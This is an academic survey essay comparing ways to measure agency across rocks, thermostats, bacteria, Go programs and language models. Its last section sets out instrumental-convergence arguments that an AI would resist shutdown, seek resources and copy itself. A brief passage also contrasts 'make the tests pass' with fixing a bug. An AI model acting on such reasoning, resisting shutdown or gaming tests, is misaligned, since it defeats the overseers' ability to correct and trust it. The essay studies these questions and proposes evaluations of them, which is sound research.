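A predictive payoff shows that attributing some goal to a system predicts its behaviour well, but other goals may predict it equally well. The ambiguity is greater when the system's beliefs are also unknown. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as its destination. It behaves exactly like a drone with a correct map that wants to put pizzas on highways. If we know what a system wants, we can often infer its beliefs from the points where it switches between choices. But Levine notes that we cannot recover both beliefs and goals from behaviour alone, even in principle, without further assumptions.

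McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a more general result. Suppose a theorist knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, and may attribute to it any beliefs about its environment and any success condition that together make its behaviour optimal. Every system then has at least one permissible interpretation. If the system is deterministic, it also has an interpretation on which its behaviour is the only optimal one. The theorist constructs this by supposing the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. For example, the theorist could interpret a falling stone as believing that it can succeed only by falling.

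In their framework the intentional stance is optional. A robot's behaviour can be explained by its mechanism or by its goals, and neither explanation refutes the other. Orseau and colleagues instead treat the two as competing hypotheses and assign probabilities to them. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way.

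The theorem rules out any test based only on whether a system's behaviour is optimal for some goal. It is a much weaker objection to a test that also counts the length of the goal. The goal "do exactly the following" must include a complete list of what the system does, so it is no shorter than the mechanical rule and has no predictive payoff. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework lacks a way to say which interpretations are more natural or useful, and they regard this as a crucial missing part of Dennett's idea. They suspect that the limits on what real systems can compute will provide one.

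Their framework also gives an unexpected result about belief. Suppose a system wants to succeed at least once but can't tell whether it already has. There is a 90% chance that it has succeeded, in which case only action A would bring another success, and a 10% chance that it has failed so far, in which case only action B would work. It should choose B, because its choice makes no difference if it has already succeeded. An observer could therefore interpret it as certain that it has failed, even though it has probably succeeded. Behaviour that is rational for a goal may thus suggest beliefs that no neutral observer of the same evidence would hold.

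### Whether the measurement is objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their counterexamples are unconvincing. They suggest that MacDermott and colleagues' measure is too permissive, because in a grid without cheese, random wandering is indistinguishable from the pursuit of cheese. But the measure gives every mouse in such a grid a score of zero, which seems right, because the goal doesn't help predict anything. The score is also zero if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

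Their argument is stronger when it involves more than one agent. If two mice compete for the cheese and each tries to anticipate the other, each mouse's best choice depends on what it thinks the other will do. The calculation soon becomes intractable, and simplifying assumptions may remove the interaction that matters.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can avoid these problems by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This result is weak evidence about goals, because networks that sort data points into two groups don't plan or pursue anything.

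Rajcic and Søgaard's best argument concerns how finely we describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. We would predict the same run from each of these goals, so all three get the same score. An experimenter can separate them by offering bread or moving the cheese, but further distinctions will always remain. The measures aren't objective if that means there is one correct goal to discover, but they can be if it means that anyone who uses the same variables, tasks and rival description will get the same answer. Researchers have to state these choices, just as they would state a reference frame. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful if researchers make their assumptions explicit and apply them only in suitable settings.

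The distinctions that predictive payoff leaves unresolved may be the important ones in practice. "Fix the bug" and "make the tests pass" predict the same behaviour from a language model as long as the tests are sound and the model can't change them. Either goal could predict that behaviour much better than any simple rule. Someone could tell the two goals apart only by giving the model a faulty test, or permission to edit the tests, and checking what it does.

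## Cognitive light cones, persuadability and other continuous scales

When a goal predicts what a system will do, we can also ask how large the goal is and what it would take to change it. The biologist Michael Levin has proposed a scale for each. He expects cells, animals and machines to differ in how much they can do and how they do it, so he doesn't look for a line between agents and everything else.

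### How large a goal is

*The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) introduced the "cognitive light cone". In physics, an event's light cone contains every place and time that light from the event could reach, or from which light could have reached it. Levin's version is a diagram with time on the vertical axis and all three dimensions of space squeezed into the horizontal one. The system sits at the centre, in the present. Memory extends downwards into the past, anticipation extends upwards into the future, and the width shows the distance over which the system can try to affect events.

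A tick has hardly any memory or foresight and acts only on what is right next to it, so its cognitive light cone is tiny. A dog remembers a good deal but plans little, and Levin thinks nobody could get it to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. Humans can remember for most of a century, anticipate decades ahead and work on problems that affect the whole planet. Levin places bacteria on this scale in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), where he says microbes have minimal memory and can do little more than follow local gradients.

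In 2019, Levin described the boundary as the most distant events that a system can measure and tries to regulate. In the 2022 paper, the distances stand for the size of the goals a system can represent and work towards, whatever the range of its senses, so sharper senses alone don't make a larger cone. A seismometer, for example, picks up earthquakes on the other side of the world but isn't trying to bring anything about. Someone who saves for a grandchild's education is working towards something she can't sense and may not live to see.

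Levin uses the idea to explain cancer. The cells of a healthy body maintain organs for decades, often for longer than any one cell lives. A cancer cell has lost electrical contact with its neighbours and maintains only itself, and it may kill the body within a year. On his account, its goals have shrunk in both space and time. In experiments he cites, changing the voltage across the membranes of certain cells in genetically normal tadpoles made pigment cells behave like a spreading cancer, and an opposite change stopped human cancer genes from causing tumours. These results are good evidence that electrical signals matter in cancer, but a biologist could accept them without ascribing goals to cells.

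Levin calls the diagram semi-quantitative and says it needs much more work before researchers can readily apply it to animals or AI. One difficulty is deciding how far ahead a goal extends. Levin says a rat can't care about what will happen in the next town in two months' time, but a homeowner can program a thermostat in November to warm the house on a date in January. The thermostat's goal therefore seems to extend further ahead than the rat's goals can. Levin could reply that the thermostat does nothing about January until that day, when it merely compares the temperature with a new number. That seems right, but it means we can't judge a goal's size by the date attached to it. We have to find out what the system does beforehand to bring the goal about.

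### From rewiring to reasons

Levin's other scale, persuadability, orders systems by the most efficient way to change what they do. To change a mechanical clock, someone has to alter its parts. A thermostat's user can just reset the dial, without knowing how the device will reach the new temperature. An animal trainer doesn't even need to know how the animal stores its goals, because the animal changes them itself in response to rewards and punishments. People are at the far end of the scale, and they may change their plans and values because of an argument.

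Each step requires less knowledge of the mechanism and leaves more of the work to the system. Levin's example is a pigeon that has to tell dance videos from martial arts videos. A trainer can teach it to do this with rewards, whereas an engineer who treated it as a clock would have to read and control its individual neurons, which nobody can do.

Levin holds that experiments, not definitions, should settle where a system belongs on the scale. Like Dennett, he judges a description by its usefulness, but for him that includes helping people control a system as well as predict it. He proposes that researchers try different kinds of intervention and compare the results with the effort and knowledge each one takes. We gain nothing by ascribing hopes to a thermostat. Nor should we say that a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, since thermodynamics already explains what it does.

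Chis-Ciure and Levin write in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* that simulated gene regulatory networks, sets of genes that switch one another on and off, can learn by association. After two nodes are repeatedly stimulated together, one of them triggers a response that previously only the other could trigger, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a bell. If real networks do the same, doctors might be able to retrain them with a schedule of drugs, instead of altering the genes or their connections as biologists usually try to do.

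Training may not work on *E. coli*. Chis-Ciure and Levin cite a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues, which found that the evidence for associative learning in single-celled organisms is limited and that some of it hasn't replicated. Chemical signals can still steer a bacterium, so it seems to belong somewhere between the thermostat and the pigeon.

A system can have more than one position on this scale. In his essay *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin says that an orthopaedic surgeon should treat the body as a machine and a psychotherapist shouldn't. He regards words such as "machine" as proposals about which tools to use on a system, so the best choice depends on the purpose, as with reference frames.

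### Search efficiency

Neither of these scales gives a number. Chis-Ciure and Levin supply one by comparing an organism with blind chance:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_blind is the average time, energy or number of steps a random search needs to reach a goal, and τ_agent is the same average for the organism. In a hypothetical case where a random search takes 1,000 steps and an organism takes 10, K is log₁₀(1,000/10) = 2. An organism that does no better than chance scores 0, and each further point means it is ten times as efficient.

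Their first case is the amoeba *Dictyostelium* crawling 100 micrometres, about ten times its length, towards a chemical signal. They estimate that a cell moving at random would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds and that the amoeba takes about 100, which gives a K of 2.18 to 2.30. But their description of its movement suggests that 100 seconds is too short. The cell crawls by putting out bulges about 3 micrometres long, roughly one every 15 seconds. Even if each bulge carried it forward by its full length, the journey would take about 500 seconds, and K would be about 1.5 or 1.6.

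The other case is a flatworm that adapts to a poison. Barium chloride destroys the worm's head within three days, but by day 37 the worm has usually grown a new head that tolerates it. About 2,700 gene transcripts are present at different levels in the new head than in the old one. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that only ten of them need to change, which leaves about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all. The worm takes 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

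Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate very conservative, but it assumes in effect that only one combination works. If a million combinations worked, a random search would find one about a million times sooner and K would fall to about 15. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as the random search it uses for comparison.

The choice of random search also determines which systems score zero. A rock rolling into a valley reaches the bottom far sooner than one moving in random directions, so it could have a high K. To prevent this, we could use Chis-Ciure and Levin's rule that the random search must obey the same constraints as the system, and count gravity as a constraint. The rock's K would then be close to 0. But chemistry constrains an amoeba much as gravity constrains a rock, and if we counted all of the amoeba's chemistry as a constraint, the "random" cell would do exactly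 what the real one does. So K has a zero point, but to place it we have to decide which physical facts to treat as constraints and which as part of the organism's skill.

They also estimate how far ahead each organism looks, but these estimates measure how long a process takes, not the size of the organism's light cone. For the amoeba, the estimate is about a third of a second, the time the signal takes to diffuse across the cell. For the flatworm, it is six hours, the length of one phase of its stem cells' division cycle. A process can be slow without involving any foresight, as when concrete takes weeks to harden.

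### Control from within

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, grade agency by a system's internal structure. They say something is goal-directed when a larger field guides it, as polarised light in the sky guides a dung beetle away from the dung pile. Beetles get lost when experimenters block their view of the sky. In this sense even a falling rock is minimally goal-directed, because gravity guides it. Agency requires the guide and the thing it guides to be inside the same system. A swimmer acts as an agent when she leaves the shore to escape noisy children, because her own wants direct her muscles, but not when a rip current carries her out.

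A system generally has more agency if it has more nested levels of control and more parallel chains of control. A rock has negligible agency, a bacterium has some, a beetle has more and a human has far more. Babcock and McShea add that this is a rule of thumb, because many levels make a high degree of agency possible but don't guarantee it.

Babcock and McShea's account doesn't require life. On their account, hurricanes have a little agency, because their rotating winds direct the eye and the wall of cloud around it. More surprisingly, a bacterium swimming aimlessly has more agency than one following a food gradient, because nothing outside is steering it. They welcome this result. They think organisms do best by giving up some agency to their surroundings, and point out that a bacterium that never enters a food gradient will starve. Their view is coherent, but it means a system's agency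 can increase while its ability to get what it needs declines.

### Cognition spaces

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026, with Levin as a co-author) places systems in three separate spaces, each with three axes, rather than on one scale. The first space is for systems that mostly lack neurons, such as bacteria, slime moulds and lab-grown tissues. Its axes are spatial, computational and developmental complexity, and only relative positions matter because the distances have no units. The second compares animals, swarms and robots by agency, computation and interaction between agents. The third is for pairs of humans and AI systems, and its axes include how much control the human keeps.

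In the space for animals and robots, artificial systems cluster at high computation and low agency. Solé and colleagues point out that engineers can copy, pause and restart these systems without loss, and that their goals come from outside. But the gap between animals and machines partly reflects how they define agency. They use a quantity V for how far a system is from breaking down, and write the expected total of V over a period as J(π), where π is the system's policy. Agency is then

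A = |∂J/∂π|

or how much the system's prospects of survival depend on its choices. A program that survives equally well whatever it does scores 0, however clever it is. The low scores for machines therefore follow from the life-based criterion, and don't provide independent support for it.

This measure also conflicts with Babcock and McShea's. It gives a high score to a hungry bacterium in a food gradient, because the bacterium's life depends on which way it swims, whereas Babcock and McShea say the gradient *reduces* its agency. Both scales are continuous and include bacteria, but they rank the same cell with and without the gradient in opposite orders.

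### The five test systems

The table places the test systems on all five scales. Some of the placements for the rock and the bacterium come from the theorists, and the others are based on their definitions.

| System | Size of its goals | Easiest way to change what it does | Search efficiency | Internal control | Do its choices affect its survival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rock | None | Push it | About 0 if gravity is a constraint | Negligible | No |
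| Thermostat | One room, now | Reset the dial | Above 0 | Slight | No |
| *E. coli* | Its immediate surroundings, for a few seconds | Change the chemicals around it | Probably similar to the amoeba's | Some | Yes |
| Frozen Go player | One game | Retrain it | Very high | Depends on what counts as a level | No |
| Language model on a long task | The task, or longer if it keeps records | Give it an instruction or a reason | High on tasks it does well | Depends on whether its tools count as part of it | Hardly |

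The Go player ranks very differently on different scales. It is far better than a thermostat at finding its way to a goal, but it ranks below the thermostat on persuadability. A tenant can give the thermostat a new goal by turning a dial, but engineers would have to change the Go player's parameters to make it play for a draw, because it has no dial, does not respond to arguments and no longer learns from rewards. This places it near the mechanical clock on the persuadability scale.

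The language model seems to sit near the human end. If someone explains that a test is wrong because the specification has changed, the model may correct the test and leave the program alone. But Levin says a system at that end must understand an argument, not merely react to a signal. We could check this by giving the model good and bad arguments of similar length and tone. If the bad ones work just as well, the model is responding to something other than the reasons. Asking the model why it changed course wouldn't help much, since the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats such self-reports as weak evidence.

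It's harder to say how large the model's goals are. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) observes that a language model can't form memories or carry out long-term plans by itself. But a "language agent" built around one has files that record its beliefs, desires and plans. The agent's light cone could extend over weeks, and deleting a file could shrink it to minutes without changing the model.

Whether such goals are the system's own is disputed. *AI Wellbeing* treats language agents as the strongest case for wellbeing in existing AI, partly because their plans work in ways familiar from human psychology. Solé and colleagues would presumably say that the goals belong to whoever supplied them. High persuadability gives this view some support. If a user can give a model a project lasting weeks and then talk it out of the project in one sentence, the model doesn't seem strongly committed to the project. A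 model that kept returning to the project after being told to stop would more plausibly have a lasting goal, although it would be less persuadable.

### Whether it matters that thermostats score above zero

Levin uses the term "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity for simple devices that keep a quantity steady. He argues that human goals must have evolved from something simpler, and that tracing them back far enough leads to circuits like a thermostat's. He even says that a minimal kind of goal-directedness runs through all of physics. If so, nothing scores zero on a scale of agency, and critics can object that calling something an agent is trivial.

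That objection works against merely saying that a system has some agency, but not against comparing systems. Although everything around us has mass, weighing things is still useful because there are agreed units and a procedure that gives different people the same result. The light cone has neither, and the objection would be better aimed at this lack than at the thermostat's score. In practice Levin also has something like a zero. He ascribes no agency to the thermos because ascribing it wouldn't improve any prediction.

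Levin replies to critics that refusing to ascribe agency also has drawbacks. He calls this reluctance "teleophobia" and thinks it keeps scientists from trying methods that might work. If everyone had assumed gene networks were mere mechanisms, nobody would have tried to train them. He also thinks that sharp categories keep researchers from using one discipline's tools in another, so people who are sure rocks are inanimate never look for memory in non-living materials.

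The pigeon example shows that such mistakes can have serious consequences. But as with yeast, a biologist can run the experiment without first deciding whether the system is an agent. Levin's reply is therefore a good argument for trying behavioural methods on unlikely systems, but a weaker one for describing those systems as agents before the results are in. The opposite mistake can also do harm, because a company that wrongly believes it can reason with a system may neglect the controls that would stop it.

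### What a regulator could measure

Persuadability is the easiest of these scales to turn into a test, because a regulator could measure it by intervening. Testers could tell a system to stop partway through a task, or give it a good reason to change its plan, and record how often it complies and how much effort they need to persuade it. The results would depend partly on the testers' skill. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that detecting intelligence in another system is also an IQ test for the observer, and a system that ignores one tester's instructions might follow another's.

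A regulator can measure how long a system keeps pursuing a goal, even though it can't observe what the system cares about. Testers could interrupt a task, introduce an unrelated one, and check after an hour or a week whether the system goes back to the first. They would have to include the memory files and tools that customers will use, since testing the model alone could greatly underestimate how long the system can pursue a goal.

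Search efficiency gives an exact number but would be easy to manipulate. Adding a thousand useless options to a task makes random search take more effort, so the efficiency score, K, rises even though the system hasn't improved. A regulator would have to fix the task, the measure of effort and the random search in advance, and even then a narrow Go program could outscore a system that can do far more. The number of levels of internal control would be even harder to standardize, because a company could describe the same software as having three levels or thirty.

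## Agency as a cluster of properties that usually occur together

A Go program ranks far above a thermostat on search efficiency but below it on persuadability. These rankings are less puzzling if agency is a cluster of properties that usually, but not always, occur together than if it is a single quantity that both scales measure.

From the late 1980s, the philosopher Richard Boyd developed an account of how a category can be a natural kind, one that exists in nature and isn't just a human convention, even though no single property is essential to membership. He called such kinds homeostatic property clusters.

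Biological species are the usual example. Horses typically have four legs and three gaits, eat plants and have complex social lives. But some horses have fewer legs or more gaits, as de Canson notes in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, and there is presumably no fixed list of properties that makes an animal a horse. Membership can also be a matter of degree, since a hybrid such as a mule has many of a horse's properties but not all. But on Boyd's account, several mechanisms keep the properties together. Members of a species exchange genes mostly with one another, they face similar selection pressures, and their development allows only limited variation. So someone who recognises a horse by a few of its features can infer many of the others.

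### Whether the mechanism matters

Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, objects that we can make such inferences whenever a cluster is stable, whatever makes it stable. He also argues that having a mechanism doesn't guarantee stability, and compares Boyd's mechanisms to the thermostat in his guest room. The thermostat is clearly a homeostatic mechanism, but if its wiring is unreliable, his guests can't count on a steady temperature. A robot built to switch the thermostat back on whenever it fails would have to be reliable too.

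Stability doesn't always require a mechanism either. The fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* are separate species, but they are so alike that biologists at first thought them physically identical. They don't interbreed, so gene exchange can't keep them alike. Slater thinks such similarities often persist just because the species share an ancestor and little has disturbed what they inherited. Natural selection may even favor divergence within a species, as when birds with short or long beaks do better than those with medium ones. A conservation biologist can still rely on what the birds have in common, because they won't diverge much in the time that matters to her.

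Slater therefore replaces the mechanism with what he calls cliquish stability. If five friends form a clique and we see three of them at the mall, the other two are probably there as well. Let F be a cluster of properties and F₁, F₂ and so on be smaller groups of properties taken from it. F is cliquishly stable if, for many of these smaller groups,

[Fᵢ]x ⇒ [F]x

Here [F]x means that x has many, though perhaps not all, of the properties in F, and ⇒ means "makes it probable that". The relation must also be robust, meaning it would still hold if circumstances were somewhat different. Slater distinguishes this from instance stability, where a particular thing with these properties tends to keep them.

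De Canson defends the requirement of a mechanism, at least for diseases. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells damage the sheath that insulates nerve fibres. This damage explains why patients may lose their vision, why lesions appear on their brain scans, why drugs that dampen the immune system often help, and why disability tends to increase. Critics reply that some kinds have no mechanism. A chemical element, for example, depends on its number of protons, which isn't a process. De Canson argues that low iron alone isn't a disease, though it might seem to be one that lacks a mechanism. It leads to a disease, anaemia, when it reduces haemoglobin and deprives tissues of oxygen.

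Another objection is that the boundaries of a mechanism depend on our interests. The body repairs some of the damage in one form of multiple sclerosis but none in another, and we can count these as one mechanism or two depending on how much detail we include. De Canson accepts this but points out that our interests don't settle everything, because no single mechanism underlies both multiple sclerosis and heart disease but nothing else.

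This defence applies only to diseases, and only if they are natural kinds, so it doesn't refute Slater's general point. But it does show what a mechanism adds. A doctor who knew only that certain symptoms occur together could predict one from another in patients like those she had already seen. If she also knew the mechanism, she could make a reasonable guess about a patient who was unlike them. Slater is right that inference requires only stability, but we can't infer from past correlations alone whether a cluster will remain stable in unfamiliar cases such as AI systems.

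### Five candidate properties

To apply Boyd's account to agency, we need a list of properties. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung proposes five, which he calls dimensions because a system can have more or less of each.

- Goal-directedness means seeking out certain states in many situations and maintaining them against disturbances. Dung ascribes goals by Dennett's standard of usefulness, under which a pocket calculator has none. A system has more of this property if it chooses actions by working out the value of their likely outcomes, and less if it has only learned which actions tend to pay off.
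- Autonomy means functioning without someone else's deliberate intervention. At a minimum, the system starts its own activity. It has more autonomy if it relies on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in.
- Efficacy means affecting the world without anyone else's mediation. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, lack efficacy but may have all the other properties.
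- Planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time. At a minimum, the system must have learned that some outcomes are worth bringing about because they lead to others. Many animals meet this condition, including scrub jays.
- Intentionality, in Dung's sense, means acting for reasons. (It doesn't mean being about something, as it did for Adams.) He thinks it is enough to have beliefs and to be able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether there are less demanding ways to qualify.

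Dung considers goal-directedness a precondition for the rest. A robot that moved at random might start its own activity and affect its surroundings, but he wouldn't call it an agent. The other four are conceptually independent, so a system could in principle have any combination of them. They can still usually occur together, just as having four legs and eating plants are independent ideas but go together in horses.

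Treating Dung's five dimensions as one of Boyd's homeostatic property clusters is a proposal, not an established theory, and Dung doesn't make this claim. The proposal combines several existing ideas. Deery (2021) argues that free will is such a cluster, building on work by Andrew Sims (not Matthew Sims, who wrote about yeast). In *The essence of agency is discovered, not defined*, Andrew Sims argues that our concept of an agent refers directly to agents. If so, we could refer to agents and still have to find out what agency is, much as people could refer to water before they knew its chemistry. People discussing AI safety online also sometimes describe agents informally as an empirical cluster.

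Combining Boyd's account with Dung's also requires a compromise, because no property is essential in Boyd's account, but Dung requires at least minimal goal-directedness. We could treat goal-directedness as only the most important property in the cluster, in which case the random robot would be a marginal agent. Or we could keep Dung's requirement and let the other four properties vary.

### How the test systems score

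The table applies Dung's definitions to the five test systems. He doesn't discuss thermostats himself, and his remarks on language models mostly concern those without tools.

| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rock | None | None | None | None | None |
| Thermostat | Minimal | Minimal, once switched on | High, within one room | None | None |
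| *E. coli* | Minimal | Minimal | High, in its immediate surroundings | None | None |
| Frozen Go player | Minimal, unless it also compares outcomes | Low | Low, since it acts only in a game | At least minimal | Doubtful |
| Language model on a long task | Clear | Needs a request, then works alone | Moderate, through its tools | Considerable on tasks it does well | Disputed |

The cluster account makes the thermostat a marginal case of agency. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that graded agency is too liberal, because we can say exactly which properties the thermostat lacks. But the bacterium has almost the same properties as the thermostat. Its responses to chemicals are inherited, so they don't count as planning, and nobody suggests that it reflects on its reasons. The only difference is that someone has to install the thermostat and switch it on.

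Enactivists would object that this leaves out self-producing organisation. We could add it to the cluster without making it essential, which would rank the bacterium above the thermostat and count somewhat against machines without excluding them. Dung might resist, since he wants an account of agency that is neutral about a system's origin and material. But he could accept self-production as one more dimension if it weren't restricted to biological materials.

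The Go player and the language model each have some of the properties but lack others. The Go player may have learned to give up a piece now for a better position later, but it never does anything outside the game. A language model without tools can write a detailed plan and give reasons for it. But, as Dung points out, it does nothing until someone gives it a prompt, and it can affect the world only if someone acts on its text. Developers can remove both limits without retraining the model by writing a program that keeps calling it and lets it run commands that edit files.

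*Decomposing agency*, an online essay, divides agency differently, into goals, awareness of the situation, and the capacities to plan and to carry out plans. People already separate these to some extent, as when a management consultant supplies a plan for a company that has its own goals and staff. The essay suggests that AI could take this further, because a system could supply one component without being a full agent. If developers built most AI this way, finding one of these properties in a system would be poor evidence that it had the others.

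### What holds the properties together

Metabolism is an obvious candidate for explaining why goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy occur together in organisms. An organism that has to find its own food needs to seek some conditions and avoid others, act without being told, and affect its situation. Babcock and McShea describe a common view that agency comes from the way a living system's parts function together, giving it control over itself. This would explain why all three properties occur together in minimal form throughout life, as Dung thinks they do.

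But metabolism doesn't explain planning or acting for reasons, since bacteria metabolise and do neither. Natural selection may help explain why planning occurs with other properties of agency. The ability to plan uses resources and does little good to an animal that can't carry out its plans, so selection should rarely produce planners without efficacy. Slater would question whether this is a mechanism in Boyd's sense, because philosophers of biology disagree about whether natural selection is a cause or a statistical description of births and deaths. Either way, we can infer that an animal that plans almost certainly has goals and can act on them, but we can't infer planning from acting on goals, since most living things that act on goals don't plan.

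The five properties aren't cliquishly stable across all of life, because an organism that has goals, starts its own activity and affects its surroundings isn't necessarily likely to have the other two. Dung expects all mammals to have at least minimal planning, so the cluster should be more stable among them.

Mechanisms within each individual may also keep the properties together. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which applies Boyd's account to general intelligence in AI, lists brain development, the strengthening of connections between neurons, and executive control among the mechanisms that do this for a person's abilities. Schooling and shared culture have a similar effect across a population. These mechanisms help keep a person's reasoning, memory and perception working together when she is tired or distracted.

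In AI systems, training might play a similar part. If developers rewarded a model only when it completed a long task, training would tend to produce planning and the ability to notice mistakes together, because a model with only one of them would often fail. The software around the model supplies much of the rest, such as memory, tools and the loop that keeps it running. Commercial demand may also favour combining these properties, since a customer who wants a bug fixed would rather not carry out each step herself.

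These mechanisms are less dependable than metabolism. Like the thermostat in Slater's guest room, they work only as long as someone keeps them switched on. A developer can remove the tools and leave everything else intact, whereas an animal that loses the use of its limbs usually dies. But people and animals that can't act for themselves sometimes survive because others care for them, so living things can also lack efficacy while keeping the other properties.

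Boyd originally also allowed that the properties may favour one another directly, without a separate underlying mechanism. De Canson says most of the literature ignores this possibility. Dung gives a possible example when he warns that a system without autonomy or efficacy might find ways to gain them over time. A system that planned towards a goal might look for ways to act on its own because that would help it succeed. If AI systems did this reliably, planning would be evidence of future autonomy, even in a system that had none when its developers tested it.

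### One explanatory property

Agency might instead depend on a single property. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines it by the ability to model what would result from different actions, a definition meant to cover both natural and artificial agents. The article calls this ability "super-explanatory," a term de Canson also uses for a property that explains why the others in a kind occur together.

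Identifying agency with modelling outcomes is simpler than treating it as a cluster, and it would explain planning well, along with why some systems choose actions by the value of their outcomes. It doesn't explain autonomy or efficacy, though. A navigation app can compare the results of taking different roads, but only when a driver asks, and the driver does the steering. If modelling outcomes is enough to make the app an agent, we can't infer that an agent will do anything unasked.

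### Inferences from animals to AI

When a dog opens a cupboard to get food, we expect it to try again if someone moves the food, to do so without being asked, and to learn to open the new cupboard if its latch is different. These expectations are usually correct because persistence, initiative and learning occur together in dogs. We also expect someone who can explain her reasons clearly to be able to start a project by herself, but a language model without tools may explain its reasons just as clearly and be unable to start anything.

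The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If we watched an animal for years and it never acted without prompting, we could reasonably conclude that it wasn't able to. But a language model may never have acted without prompting only because nobody has connected it to the software it would need.

Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, give another reason for caution. They distinguish kinds by the trajectories things follow as they develop or evolve, as well as by the properties they end up with. A person and a language model could score the same on all five of Dung's dimensions today and still belong to different kinds, because one grew up and the other learned from text and rewards. Their scores might then change differently. Practice would probably improve the person's planning, whereas the model's parameters might stay fixed until its developers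 replaced it.

A frozen model keeps the abilities its parameters support for as long as the surrounding software stays the same. This instance stability gives us no reason to infer one ability from another. That inference requires cliquish stability, which researchers could test for by scoring many AI systems on each property separately and checking whether some scores predict the others.

One method Dung describes tests whether a rat is pursuing an outcome or following a habit. Experimenters train the rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unappealing. If it still presses the lever just as often, it is probably acting from habit. Researchers could give a language model a similar test by telling it partway through a task that the user no longer needs the result. They could then repeat the test with different tools, memory and instructions. If the correlation between the properties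 of agency disappeared whenever the software changed, it would be of little use for predicting what the next system will do.

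## Whether dangerous agency requires self-maintenance

A language model that repairs programs doesn't produce or sustain itself, so on the life-based definition it isn't an agent. Some biologists and philosophers think a machine with no goals of its own can't want to escape anyone's control, so the danger from AI comes from the people who build and use it. Many AI safety researchers reply that a machine can be dangerous just by being good at reaching a goal, whoever supplied it.

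### Imitation without agency

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that no program running on a conventional computer can be an agent. Like the enactivists, he traces an organism's goals to the way it produces itself. By contrast, a program's objective, data and computing environment all come from people, even if the objective is as general as completing sentences. Jaeger concludes that a program either acts on someone else's behalf or doesn't act at all.

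He adds that programs operate in a "small world", where somebody has already defined every problem they could face, while organisms live in a "large world" of scarce and misleading information and have to work out what their problems are before they can solve them.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the 2009 definition to language models in detail. It's hard to say what the individual would be, because the trained network is a fixed set of operations and the hardware runs the same way whatever it processes. A model's standards come from the error that its developers trained it to reduce, so nothing is at stake for the model itself. The model is also mostly reactive, because a prompt sets it going. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes. They concede that memory files, tools and planning let a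 model shape its own later inputs, which makes it more of a source of its own actions. But they think it still isn't an agent, because it has no self or norms of its own.

Soto and Sonnenschein reach the same verdict using the work of the philosopher Alvaro Moreno, who holds that an autonomous system must actively maintain its own identity. They conclude that any harm AI might do is entirely attributable to its designers and users, and they want regulation whether or not machines can ever be agents. Jaeger also wants regulation. He thinks AI is extremely unlikely to escape human control, and worries instead about deceptive uses of narrow systems.

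Even if Soto and Sonnenschein's claim about responsibility is right, it doesn't make the machines any safer. A dog's owner may be responsible for a bite that nobody ordered, but she still needs to know what makes the dog bite. Jaeger's conclusion about risk depends more on his prediction that programs can't cope with ill-defined situations than on his denial that they are agents. If that prediction is wrong, a program that only imitates an agent could do much of what people fear from a real one.

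### Why almost any goal makes survival useful

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. Unless its designers took special care, it would resist being switched off, because it couldn't win games while off. It would also try to acquire resources and copy itself onto other machines. The robot could do this without valuing its own existence, as long as it worked out that existing helps it win.

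The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He used the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. One is self-preservation, because an agent can usually do more for a goal about the future if it still exists then. Bostrom also listed keeping one's present goals, since an agent whose goals change will stop working towards the old ones.

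Enactivists derive a bacterium's goals from its need to keep itself going, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom derive the need to keep going from a goal. The two kinds of self-preservation should also lead to different behavior. A system that keeps running only to complete a task has no reason to resist being switched off once the task is done, or if another system will finish it just as well.

### Three outcomes against one

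Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally, but Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a related result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a system can either allow itself to be shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best by the system's goal, the optimal policy is to stay on in three cases out of four.

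We can check this by counting. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, and one of the other outcomes gets it in the remaining 18. In general, if staying on leaves n outcomes open and shutdown leaves one, the share of cases in which staying on is optimal is

n / (n + 1)

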